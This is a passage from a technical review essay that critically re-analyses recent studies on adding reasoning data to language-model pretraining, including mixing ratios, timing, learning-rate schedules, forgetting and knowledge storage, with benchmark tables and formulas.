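| MATH-500 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
| AIME 2024 | – | 33.8 | 32.9 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 21.2 | 17.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 25.1 | 19.3 |
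| GPQA-Diamond | – | 16.3 | 3.5 |
| MMLU | 3.8 | 21.4 | 31.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.0 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Average of the eight | – | 20.8 | 18.7 |

The combined model's lead over the baseline shrank on both mathematics benchmarks used at all three stages. Strong models have little room to improve on GSM8K, but MATH-500 left more room, and the lead there still fell from 25 points to 15. Between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the lead fell on six of eight benchmarks. The combined model's average barely changed in that last stage, from 56.9 to 56.7, while the baseline's rose from 36.1 to 37.9.

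The lead grew only on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. On MMLU, much of the growth came from the baseline's decline, from 61.67% after pretraining to 52.14% after fine-tuning and 41.10% after reinforcement learning. The combined model rose from 65.42% to 73.49% after fine-tuning and then held steady through reinforcement learning.

One possible cause is that the baseline often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. It may have reached the length limit mid-trace or used the wrong format. The best evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, where guessing on the four-option questions gives about 25%. After fine-tuning, the baseline scored 15.91% and the long-trace model only 8.46%, and wrong choices alone are unlikely to explain scores that far below chance. If the long-trace model was right on at least a quarter of the questions it answered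 readably, it gave readable answers to at most 34% of all the questions. Kopiczko and colleagues' models had a similar problem after a single pass of fine-tuning.

Akter and colleagues report that, averaged over all three fine-tuning datasets, the baseline scored 20.92 on the science tests and the reasoning-pretrained models scored 34.77. They cite other recent work in which reasoning-focused post-training barely improved science scores, and they take the gap as a sign that reasoning data in pretraining builds abstract skills that carry across subjects. But random guessing on those three tests would average about 20. The baseline scored 35.83 after fine-tuning on OpenThoughts, so its average with the other two datasets must have been about 13.5, well below guessing. It had scored 61.67% on MMLU before fine-tuning, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain such low scores.

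Forgetting is the other likely cause. Fine-tuning on long mathematical traces may have damaged the baseline's general knowledge, while models already trained on similar text needed to change less. That would be a real benefit of reasoning data in pretraining, but a different one from better reasoning. Neither explanation fits perfectly, because during reinforcement learning the baseline's GPQA-Diamond score rose to 28.16% while its MMLU score kept falling, even though both tests use multiple-choice questions. The published tables give only accuracy, and a count of unfinished and unreadable answers would help to tell the two causes apart.

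The baseline's low multiple-choice scores explain only a small part of the final gap. If the baseline had kept its original 61.67% on MMLU, the average lead after reinforcement learning would have been 16.2 points instead of 18.7. Without MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the lead is 16.3 points. Unfinished answers could also have lowered the baseline's mathematics scores, especially on AIME, where solutions are long. They probably matter less on GSM8K, where the baseline scored 83.83% and so must have finished most of its answers.

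The final lead on AIME that Akter and colleagues report, 39.3%, also needs correcting. On average over the two years, the combined model solved 39.6% of the problems and the baseline 14.2%, a lead of about 25 points. The published figure is close to the combined model's own score.

### The catch-up test

To test whether more fine-tuning could close the gap, Akter and colleagues doubled the baseline's fine-tuning on OpenThoughts. They compared it with the weakest of the reasoning-pretrained models, which had the normal amount:

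| Tests | Baseline | Baseline with doubled fine-tuning | Long-trace model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 benchmarks) | 42.79 | 48.05 | 50.52 |
| Science (3 benchmarks) | 35.83 | 40.69 | 40.00 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 10.48 | 14.60 | 24.76 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 30.59 | 32.70 | 34.06 |
| Average | 29.92 | 34.01 | 37.33 |

The first version of the paper reports a 7.39-point gain from doubling because it compares the doubled baseline with an average over all three fine-tuning datasets. The project page uses the matching baseline and reports a gain of 4.09 points.

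The doubled baseline still finished 3.32 points behind, which Akter and colleagues take as proof that the catch-up hypothesis is false. About three quarters of the difference comes from LiveCodeBench, which counts for as much in this average as all four mathematics benchmarks together. If all nine benchmarks had equal weight, the difference would be 2.1 points. The doubled baseline was slightly ahead on science, but probably only because the long-trace model did so badly on GPQA-Diamond. If the long-trace model had guessed at random on that benchmark, it would have led on science by almost 5 points. So the long-trace model was probably better, but by an uncertain and fairly small margin.

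A more serious problem is that the models saw different amounts of reasoning data. Akter and colleagues frame the question as how to divide a fixed budget $B$ of reasoning data between pretraining and fine-tuning:

$$B = |D^{\text{PT}}_{\text{res}}| + |D^{\text{SFT}}_{\text{res}}|$$

A fair test of timing would hold $B$ constant and change only the split. At 10,000 tokens per trace, 4.8 million samples come to about 48 billion tokens, which gives these rough totals:

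| Model | Reasoning tokens in pretraining | Reasoning tokens in fine-tuning | Total | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 48 billion | 48 billion | 29.92 |
| Baseline with doubled fine-tuning | 0 | 96 billion | 96 billion | 34.01 |
| Long-trace model | 80 billion | 48 billion | 128 billion | 37.33 |
| Combined model | 80 billion | 48 billion | 128 billion | 50.95 |

Even the doubled baseline had only three quarters of the long-trace model's total. If each further doubling of its fine-tuning added 4.09 points, the baseline would reach about 35.7 at 128 billion tokens, within 2 points of the long-trace model. This estimate extrapolates from only two results, so it is rough, but it suggests that timing may matter little when the data and its quantity are the same.

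On the same line, the baseline would still be 15 points behind the combined model at an equal number of reasoning tokens. To close the gap, the baseline would need about 35 times the original fine-tuning, which is more tokens than pretraining used. Repeating OpenThoughts is a poor substitute for what the combined model learned. However, the combined model had also trained on the Nemotron collection, and the baseline never saw most of those problems in this test. The combined model's advantage could come from the variety of the data as easily as from the timing.

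*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that moving the same reasoning examples into post-training can't fully recover the benefit. None of the published comparisons quite tests that claim. To test it, the baseline would have needed to train on 80 billion tokens of the Nemotron collection after pretraining, then go through the usual fine-tuning on OpenThoughts. Fine-tuning on 4.8 million Nemotron samples, with no further training, is a much weaker treatment.

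There is a good case for comparing total training instead, because the reasoning data in pretraining replaced general text and so required no extra computing. All the models trained on 1 trillion tokens before fine-tuning. The doubled baseline then trained for about 48 billion tokens more than the long-trace model and still did worse. A developer who has the Nemotron collection and is about to start pretraining therefore has good reason to include it, whatever explains the gain. The missing comparison matters more to someone with a finished base model who wants to know whether it is too late to get the same benefit.

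Equal scores wouldn't be conclusive either, because the two models might respond differently to later training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that scores straight after post-training don't reliably predict how well a model keeps an ability when developers fine-tune it again.

### Diverse data in pretraining, long traces in fine-tuning

Based on their results, Akter and colleagues recommend using broad, varied reasoning data in pretraining and a smaller amount of high-quality data in fine-tuning. The abstract gives the gains as 11% and 15%, which are closer to the leads over the baseline (11.4 and 15.1 points) than to the differences between datasets. The model pretrained on diverse data led the long-trace model by 9.1 points after pretraining, and OpenThoughts beat the other fine-tuning datasets by 13 to 14 points.

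The evidence for the pretraining half of the rule is mainly that 9-point difference. The diverse model was still 9.4 points ahead after fine-tuning, even though the long-trace model had by then trained on the fine-tuning data in both stages. But the two datasets differ in much more than diversity. The diverse model trained mostly on new problems, each short enough to fit in the context, while the long-trace model trained on the same 1.2 million problems six or seven times, often split into pieces. Comparing short, varied examples with equally short examples from a narrow range would isolate diversity better.

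Fine-tuning reversed the order of the datasets. These are averages over the three reasoning-pretrained models, with the baseline for comparison:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Average | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning data | Nemotron collection | 31.54 | 32.28 | 28.43 | 10.85 | 54.61 |
| With reasoning data | Both | 31.21 | 30.91 | 27.73 | 9.79 | 56.41 |
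| With reasoning data | OpenThoughts | 44.99 | 58.66 | 48.14 | 29.63 | 43.56 |
| Baseline | OpenThoughts | 29.92 | 42.79 | 35.83 | 10.48 | 30.59 |

The wrong fine-tuning data could cancel the benefit of reasoning data in pretraining. The baseline fine-tuned on OpenThoughts beat the reasoning-pretrained models fine-tuned on the Nemotron collection by more than 10 points in mathematics and 7 in science. It was far behind only in instruction following, where the shorter and more varied Nemotron examples worked better.

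Adding OpenThoughts to the Nemotron collection made no difference, which is unsurprising because OpenThoughts supplies only 0.4% of the combined samples. If Akter and colleagues drew their 4.8 million samples in proportion to the datasets' sizes, about 21,000 were long traces.

"Quality" in fine-tuning is also hard to separate from quantity. For the same number of samples, OpenThoughts supplied about 48 billion tokens of traces and the Nemotron collection under 3 billion. To check whether the source of the data matters, Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the diverse model on only the 7.1 million Nemotron samples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about three quarters of them mathematics. Its average score rose from 32.84 to 42.71 and its mathematics score from 28.38 to 60.95, but its instruction-following score fell from 57.61 to 39.87.

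Long traces therefore help even when they come from the same uneven collection. But the filter also changed the subject matter, and each selected sample had at least seven times as many tokens as an average one. A comparison with equal token counts and the same share of mathematics would show how much of the gain depends on longer reasoning.

### A benefit that appeared after fine-tuning

Adding OpenThoughts to the Nemotron collection in pretraining barely changed the average score at first. Straight after pretraining, the combined model averaged 64.07 and the diverse model 64.09, though the combined model was almost 9 points worse on MATH-500. After both models were fine-tuned on OpenThoughts, the combined model led by 4.25 points on average and was ahead on all nine benchmarks. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect, meaning that the long traces gave the model an ability that appeared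 only after fine-tuning. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how pretraining data could produce such latent abilities.

The tests may have hidden the benefit instead. Those run right after pretraining gave each model a few solved problems and then a new one to solve. A model that has learned to write very long solutions may do badly on such a test, and fine-tuning would fix this. The combined model's lower MATH-500 score at that stage fits this explanation, but its slightly higher GSM8K score doesn't.

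The combined model had also trained on some of the fine-tuning examples during pretraining. This repetition might have caused overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and does worse on new problems. Akter and colleagues reply that the long-trace model, which trained on OpenThoughts in both stages, beat the baseline, which trained on it only in fine-tuning. They suggest that a model learns the patterns gradually in pretraining and that fine-tuning then reinforces them.

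Their comparison is good evidence against harmful overfitting, but it doesn't establish that long traces in pretraining would help a model that is later fine-tuned on different problems. If the combined model's reasoning data was sampled from the two datasets in proportion to their tokens, only about 3% of it, or under 3 billion tokens, came from OpenThoughts. That would be very little data for a gain of 4.25 points, so it would be worth training a second pair of models before relying on the result.

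### More fine-tuning data

Akter and colleagues warn that simply adding fine-tuning data can do harm. When they doubled the Nemotron data used to fine-tune the diverse model, its mathematics score fell from 28.38 to 23.46. But its science score rose by 4.4 points and its code score by 1.6, and its overall average went from 32.84 to 32.99. These results support a narrower claim than the general warning, because the extra data hurt mathematics but left the average almost unchanged.

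For comparison, OpenThoughts was added to the 7.1 million long Nemotron samples, and the average score rose from 42.66 to 43.04. The paper describes this as a consistent gain from only 0.4% more samples, but the science score fell by 1.5 points and the code score did not change. The 0.4% seems to refer to the full Nemotron collection, since the 1.2 million OpenThoughts samples would enlarge the filtered set by 17%. A difference of 0.38 points between single runs is too small to support a rule about how to expand fine-tuning data.

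The doubled baseline is a better guide. More passes over OpenThoughts raised its scores in all four groups of tests, including by 5.3 points in mathematics. More fine-tuning can therefore help when the data consists of long, good traces, but the experiment didn't include enough passes to show where that benefit ends.

### A larger share of reasoning data

In the conference version, Akter and colleagues also raised the share of reasoning data in the combined model's pretraining from 20% to 40%, which would double the total to 160 billion tokens if the schedule stayed the same. The average score after pretraining rose from 64.07 to 67.28, with gains in mathematics, science and code and no loss on general tasks. This 3.2-point gain was much smaller than the 11.4 points that the first 80 billion tokens had added over the baseline, but 20% was evidently below the best share for these tests.

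A larger share also slightly weakened instruction following. The best proportion probably varies with the field and the dataset. Huang and colleagues likewise found that it depends on how long the reasoning chains are and how many of the relevant facts they cover.

Akter and colleagues also repeated part of the work with a 1.2-billion-parameter standard transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, and found the same trends. The benefit is therefore unlikely to depend on the hybrid design. They did not test whether it holds for much larger models or for pretraining runs many times longer than 1 trillion tokens.

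## How much reasoning data to mix in, and when

Akter and colleagues compared pretraining with and without reasoning data, but they did not design their experiment to find the best share of reasoning data. Finding that share and the best time to start adding the data takes dozens of runs, so researchers usually use much smaller models. Huang and colleagues derived a formula for a toy reasoning task and then trained 150-million-parameter models on mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters and measured the benefit after fine-tuning.

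In both studies, starting to mix in reasoning data early worked better than starting late, probably in part because the learning rate falls during training. The best proportion of reasoning data is harder to determine because it depends heavily on how much the developer has.

### Knowing a fact and using it in a chain

Huang and colleagues' toy task is called state tracking. It has a set of entities and a set of relations, and each relation leads from any entity to exactly one other. In a version written in ordinary English, the entities are people, and a single fact is a statement such as "Nevaeh's assessor is Jesse" or "Jesse's trainer is Delaney". A problem gives a starting person and a chain of $L$ relations, and the model has to name the person at the end. Starting from Nevaeh and following "assessor" and then "trainer" leads to Delaney, with $L = 2$.

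The model trains on single-fact examples, which together cover every fact, and on reasoning traces, which show all the steps of a chain. A fraction $q$ of the facts never appears in any trace, so the model may have learned that Jesse's trainer is Delaney without ever having used that fact in a chain. Every test chain contains at least one such fact, so memorising the traces isn't enough to solve it.

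A small one-layer transformer did best on a mixture of single facts and traces. Longer chains generally increased the share of single facts in the best mixture, and withholding more facts from the traces increased the share of traces. There were exceptions at three and four steps, where several mixtures did almost equally well. A 12-million-parameter model trained on the English version, with 1,024 facts, showed broadly the same pattern.

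### A formula for the best mixture

Let $\beta$ be the weight on single facts in the training loss. The traces get the remaining weight, averaged over their steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\ell_{\text{single}} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ell_{\text{step } i}$$

For a simplified, linear version of the transformer, Huang and colleagues prove that the best weight is close to

$$\beta(z)=\frac{1}{2-z+\sqrt{z^2-z+1}},\qquad z=L(1-q)$$

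when the number of facts is large. With two-step chains and a quarter of the facts withheld from traces, $z$ is 1.5, the square root is about 1.32, and the best weight is 1/1.82, or 0.55. Other cases work the same way:

| Steps in a chain ($L$) | Facts withheld from traces ($q$) | $z$ | Best weight on single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 25% | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 25% | 7.5 | 0.64 |
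| 4 | 75% | 1 | 0.50 |

It may seem odd that longer reasoning calls for more single facts. The proof explains why. Early in training, the model's improvement on withheld facts is proportional to

$$\beta\,(1-\beta)\left[\beta+\frac{1-\beta}{z}\right]$$

The first $\beta$ appears because only single-fact examples teach the withheld facts, and the factor $1-\beta$ because only traces give practice in using a fact after the first step. The bracket measures how well the model knows the facts that appear in traces, which matters because the model can't learn to chain facts it doesn't know. Single-fact examples contribute $\beta$ to that knowledge, and traces contribute $(1-\beta)/z$.

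Traces contribute less as chains get longer. Every trace has the same total weight, so each step of a four-step chain gets a quarter of it, and at the start of training the model learns facts only from the first step. Adding more single-fact examples makes up for the loss. Withholding more facts makes traces contribute more, because they then repeat a smaller set of facts more often and the model learns those facts better.

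The improvement falls off slowly on either side of the best weight. For four-step chains with a quarter of the facts withheld, an even split would still give about 95% of the best possible improvement, so the direction of the trend is more useful than the exact weight.

The linear model is also much simpler than a transformer. It has no softmax, which lets attention concentrate on a few tokens, and no nonlinear layer after attention. It represents each entity as a single number and trains on squared error instead of cross-entropy. The theorem assumes that exactly one relation leads from each entity to each other entity, which isn't true even in the one-layer experiment, with its 64 entities and 8 relations. The experiment still showed similar trends, which is somewhat reassuring.

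The theorem also fixes the training time and lets the number of facts grow, so it describes the first slight improvement of a model that has barely begun to learn. The best mixture for a long run could be different. The toy task contains nothing like ordinary prose, so the formula's weight, which is always between one third and two thirds, is not a recommended share of web text.

### The best share for a small pool of solutions

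For a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues trained 150-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each. The general text was FineMath, a corpus of mathematical web pages. The reasoning data was 277 million tokens of worked solutions from a collection called MathLake. Because the pool was so small, a larger share also meant more passes over it:

| Share of reasoning data | Approximate passes over the pool | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
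|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7 | 1.608 |
| 30% | 11 | 1.674 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 70% | 25 | 2.035 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

When solutions made up 20% of the training data, the model's average probability for the right token (a geometric mean) rose from about 17% to 20%. Most of this gain was already there at 10%, and it had nearly disappeared at 50%. The model trained only on solutions did far worse than the one trained on none. The solutions-only model's training loss fell to 0.2 while its GSM8K loss rose throughout the run, so it was clearly memorising the examples.

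The sweep shows that some reasoning data is better than none and that a small pool isn't enough for a whole training run. It doesn't show that 20% is the right share in general, because repetition increased along with the share. Running the same sweep with enough solutions to avoid repeats would separate their effects.

Huang and colleagues varied the size of the pool while keeping the number of reasoning tokens fixed. They report that the best mixing ratio rose with a larger pool and with harder problems, and they consider both results consistent with the theorem. But using a quarter of the pool also means four times as many passes over it, and they tried only three shares. They don't specify whether the ratio is FineMath's share or MathLake's. If it is MathLake's, the results contradict the theorem, under which the best share of traces falls as the traces cover more facts.

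All of these results are losses measured straight after pretraining. The worked solutions in GSM8K look much more like MathLake than like web pages, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with the format. Huang and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Gains that remained after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues did fine-tune their models before measuring them. They trained Pythia models, an open family, at four sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model saw 128 billion tokens, mostly from a web corpus called C4. Partway through, they began mixing in one of five kinds of specialised data. They then fine-tuned on a small target dataset and compared the result with a model that had trained only on C4. For the largest model, the changes in loss after fine-tuning were as follows (negative is better, and the token counts are estimates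 from the share and starting point):

| Data mixed in | Share | Starting point (tokens) | Specialised tokens | Change on GSM8K | Change on Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | 13 billion | 23 billion | −0.015 | −0.286 |
| Mathematics | 12% | 42 billion | 10 billion | −0.091 | 0.000 |
| FLAN instructions | 5% | 84 billion | 2 billion | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| General knowledge and questions | 20% | 84 billion | 9 billion | +0.001 | 0.000 |
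| Better web pages | 20% | 84 billion | 9 billion | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The mathematics mix consisted of problems with step-by-step explanations, so it was strictly reasoning data. It lowered GSM8K loss from 0.942 to 0.851, which raises the average probability of the right token from about 39% to 43%. The benefit survived fine-tuning on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. It also held up in larger models, with loss falling by 0.045 at 70 million parameters, 0.049 at 160 million, 0.039 at 410 million and 0.091 at 1 billion.

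Mid-training on FLAN, a broad collection of instructions for language tasks, did not change results on GSM8K. It also made no real difference on LIMA, a set of 1,000 general instruction examples, where one might have expected it to help. Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefits of mid-training are specific to a field and that broad instruction data has minimal effect.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Liu and colleagues chose the starting points so that no dataset would repeat, so FLAN was added last, at the smallest share, and supplied about a fifth as many tokens as the mathematics mix. None of the three mixes that began at 84 billion tokens, including FLAN, changed the 1-billion-parameter model's loss by more than 0.002 on any of the four target datasets. FLAN may be useless for these targets, or 2 billion tokens may have been too few and added too late.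 A fair comparison would give FLAN and the mathematics mix the same share and the same starting point.

### Measuring how close two datasets are

To explain why some mixes helped, Liu and colleagues propose that good mid-training data bridges the distance between web text and the fine-tuning data. They define the proximity advantage of a mix $M$ for a target dataset $T$ as

$$\text{PA}(M\to T)=\text{prox}(M,T)-\text{prox}(\text{C4},T)$$

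Here prox scores how similar two datasets' vocabularies are. It combines the cosine similarity of their token frequencies (weight 0.4), the proportion of distinct tokens they share (0.3), and a measure of how far apart their token distributions are (0.3). The calculation uses the whole mix, which for code is 20% code and 80% C4. FLAN's mix was 95% C4, which alone would keep its score close to zero.

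Mixes with a larger proximity advantage tended to give larger improvements, with a correlation of 0.87 for the 70-million-parameter model and weaker correlations for larger models. The score can therefore be used to screen candidate datasets with little compute. But it only counts tokens, so it can't distinguish a dataset that teaches reasoning from one that merely uses the same vocabulary. Shuffling all the words of every solution in the mathematics mix would destroy the reasoning without changing the score.

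### A bound on forgetting

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical sketch of how mid-training could reduce forgetting. Let $J_P$ be the loss on general pretraining text, $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data, and $\theta_0$ the model's parameters when fine-tuning begins. After $K$ steps of size $\eta$, the rise in general-text loss is at most

$$\Delta_P(K)\;\le\;-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\langle\nabla J_P(\theta_k),\nabla J_T(\theta_k)\big\rangle\;+\;L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^{\star}\big)$$

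The sum compares the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the general loss, which are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they point roughly the same way, a step that lowers the fine-tuning loss also lowers the general loss. The sum is then positive, and the minus sign in front of it lowers the bound. If they point in opposite directions, fine-tuning damages general ability and the bound rises.

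The last term is proportional to the gap between $J_T(\theta_0)$, the fine-tuning loss at the start, and $J_T^{\star}$, the lowest loss possible. $L_P$ limits how sharply the general loss can curve, and so how much a step can raise that loss beyond what the gradient predicts. A model that has already trained on similar data starts closer to $J_T^{\star}$, which makes the term smaller.

This is an upper limit on forgetting, so lowering it doesn't guarantee less forgetting. Mid-training might also make the gradients conflict more, which could cancel the benefit. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with small steps and smooth losses, while the experiments used AdamW, a more complicated optimiser.

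The measurements only partly support the idea. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model with the mathematics mix had a C4 loss of 3.018, compared with 3.134 for the model without the mix, so it kept more of its general ability. The code mix gave a much larger gain on its own target but hardly changed the C4 loss after code fine-tuning (3.070 against 3.075). After fine-tuning on science questions, the model with the code mix had a higher C4 loss than the one trained only on C4.

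Liu and colleagues also compared internal activations in the 70-million-parameter model before and after fine-tuning on code. The version with the code mix changed less in its final layer, as one would expect if it had less to learn. The two versions were very similar after fine-tuning.

### Starting early or late

Huang and colleagues tested timing by keeping the total amount of reasoning data fixed at 20% of a 10,000-step run. Some runs trained only on FineMath at first, then fitted all the reasoning data into the remaining steps:

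| Steps before reasoning data | Share of reasoning data afterwards | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

These runs are separate from the earlier sweep, so their losses are comparable only with one another. Every delay raised the loss, and Huang and colleagues recommend including reasoning data from the beginning. But a delay of 4,000 steps raised the loss by only 0.027, while the final 2,000 steps of delay added 0.558. The worst run also ended by training only on repeated solutions, which had gone badly in the earlier sweep. The results are strong evidence against saving all the reasoning data for the end, but only weak evidence that starting at step zero is better than starting a third of the way through.

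Liu and colleagues used their two smallest models to vary when code was introduced and what share of the mix it made up. An 80% share gave the lowest loss when code was introduced early, but was much worse than a 10% share when code was introduced at 105 billion tokens. Raising the share didn't make up for a later start. Of three runs, loss was lowest with 10% code from 42 billion tokens, higher with 20% from 63 billion, and highest with 30% from 84 billion. If each run continued to 128 billion tokens, those models saw roughly 9, 13 and 13 billion tokens of code, so the two that started later did worse despite seeing more code.

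Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has a "plasticity window", after which it adapts less easily to new kinds of data. A simpler explanation is that the learning rate had fallen. In their runs it followed a cosine curve from 3 × 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁶, and by 105 billion tokens it was about a tenth of its peak. Huang and colleagues' delayed runs also kept the original schedule, so if the rate fell over training, as it usually does, late data had less effect.

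*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests this explanation directly. In its main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text is trained on another 21 billion tokens, with a fixed amount of FineMath mixed in. Spreading the mathematics over more steps worked better than saving it for the end when the learning rate fell throughout this period. With a constant learning rate, saving it for the end worked better, and a final stage of pure mathematics gave the lowest loss on mathematical text. A model with 3 billion parameters, only some of them active for any one token, showed the same reversal.

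The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after adding the mathematics data and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs, the best decay took up between 10% and 40% of the period that included mathematics. So adding the data late isn't necessarily a mistake, provided the learning rate is still high at that point. Many developers start lowering the rate as soon as they change the mixture, and these results suggest they should wait longer before lowering it. The experiments measured loss on web pages about mathematics, though, and did not test reasoning after post-training.

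The learning rate doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. A low learning rate late in training should make code added then less useful, but it doesn't easily explain why a model given eight times as much code would end up worse at code. Mixing in general text seems to help independently of the learning rate. In the 70-million-parameter model, a 20% share of code from early on gave a loss of 2.504 after fine-tuning, compared with 2.530 for a complete switch to code at 83 billion tokens, even though the switch supplied about twice as much code.

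The two studies also seem to disagree about the best share of reasoning data or code when it is introduced early. Huang and colleagues found that 20% worked best, while Liu and colleagues found 80%. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the data pool. Liu and colleagues had 196 billion tokens of code, so they could make code 80% of the mix without repeating any. They also measured success only on code.

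Other work mostly favours starting early. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends adding data from a specialised field as early as possible. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that introducing data earlier brought an extra benefit in two of three fields.

### From small models to large ones

A share that works in a small run can be badly wrong in a large one, even if the two models learn in exactly the same way. The number of passes over a limited dataset is

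$$r = \frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

where $h$ is its share of the training tokens, $D_{\text{total}}$ is the length of the run and $D_{\text{target}}$ is the size of the dataset. Huang and colleagues' best share meant about 7 passes over 277 million tokens. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, the same 20% would mean more than 700 passes. A developer would need about 28 billion tokens of worked solutions to keep the repetition at 7.

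*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to analyse more than 2,000 runs. With 50 million tokens of German mixed into English, the best share of German fell from 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters to 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as much text, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German data. For a scarce dataset, the best number of passes therefore changes less with model size than the best share does, though it still varies because larger models memorise repeated data sooner.

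Developers can reduce the problem by shrinking the scarce dataset along with the test run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tried to predict the best mixture of Wikipedia articles and web text for a 1.17-billion-parameter model from a run one sixteenth as long. With the full set of articles, the prediction was off by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the set of articles to one sixteenth of its size, the error fell to 10 points.

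Model size may also affect the best mixture, separately from repetition. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that the best share of mathematics and code falls as models grow, while the best share of factual knowledge rises. *Olmix* (2026) reports that mixtures rank in much the same order on 30-million-parameter models as on 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Small runs can therefore be good for rejecting poor mixtures, even if they don't identify the best one. Neither result covers what happens after reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues list both larger models and reinforcement learning among their open questions.

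Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, tested shares on a larger model and continued training through both later stages. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base about 1.5 billion tokens of mid-training on synthetic problems from five kinds of logic puzzle. Across 30 mixtures, each kind did best with a moderate share, between 10% and 40% of the puzzle data. But the estimated best shares weren't stable, and for one kind of puzzle the estimate moved by 17.5 percentage points between the 8-billion-parameter model and one half its size.

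They took three of the mixtures through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These are average accuracies on the puzzles, with the original model for comparison:

| Mid-training mixture | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 40.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| Very uneven, with two kinds left out | 36.6 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Equal shares | 56.3 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
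| Shares chosen from the earlier results | 58.2 | 67.3 | 69.6 |

Xu and Zheng emphasise that performance gaps between puzzle types survived fine-tuning, even when they gave the weaker types extra data. But those gaps are between different puzzle types within one model, and some types are harder than others. The original model solved 83.6% of one type and 3.6% of another before any of this training.

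The comparison between mixtures suggests instead that, in this setting, fine-tuning could almost entirely make up for a poor choice of mid-training data. The mixture with equal shares scored almost 20 points higher than the uneven one before fine-tuning but no higher afterwards. The mixture with chosen shares still led no mid-training by about 4 points, but Xu and Zheng selected it using results from the same benchmark and describe the statistical evidence as marginal. Fine-tuning could make up for a poor mixture easily because its examples came from the same puzzle generators as the mid-training data.

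## Why early exposure may outlast fine-tuning

Fine-tuning almost erased the difference between two of Xu and Zheng's puzzle mixtures, but it left a large gap between Akter and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models. Researchers have suggested several ways early data could give a model something that the same data can't supply later. The model might store facts in a form it can retrieve when asked questions. It might need to change less during fine-tuning, and so overfit and forget less. Or it might gain an ability that doesn't show until post-training.

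The main experiments behind these ideas use invented biographies, specialised text such as music notation, and regression on lists of numbers. None uses long reasoning traces, so they can only suggest possible explanations for Akter and colleagues' result.

### Facts that a question can reach

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and employer's city. A six-sentence biography gives the attributes in that order, and each sentence uses one of about 50 templates. Since the people don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the training data.

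They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the biographies, plus direct questions about half of the people, such as which city someone was born in. Some models saw the questions mixed in with the biographies from the start. Others saw only biographies in pretraining and met the questions in fine-tuning. The test asked about the other half of the people, whose biographies the models had read but whose questions they had never seen:

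| Biographies of each person | When the model saw questions | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| One | During pretraining | 86.6% |
| One | Only in fine-tuning | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | Only in fine-tuning | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences shuffled | Only in fine-tuning | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | Only in fine-tuning | 96.6% |

The model that scored 9.7% had memorised the biographies. Given the preceding text of a biography, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. A larger model and 1,350 passes over the data didn't solve the problem, and neither did a wide range of fine-tuning settings. Birth dates, which always come directly after the name, accounted for more than half of the 9.7% average. The model got them right 33% of the time.

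To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pretrained model and trained a simple classifier to read attributes from its internal activations. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the preceding details together instead of to the person, and a question that gives only the name doesn't supply those details. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

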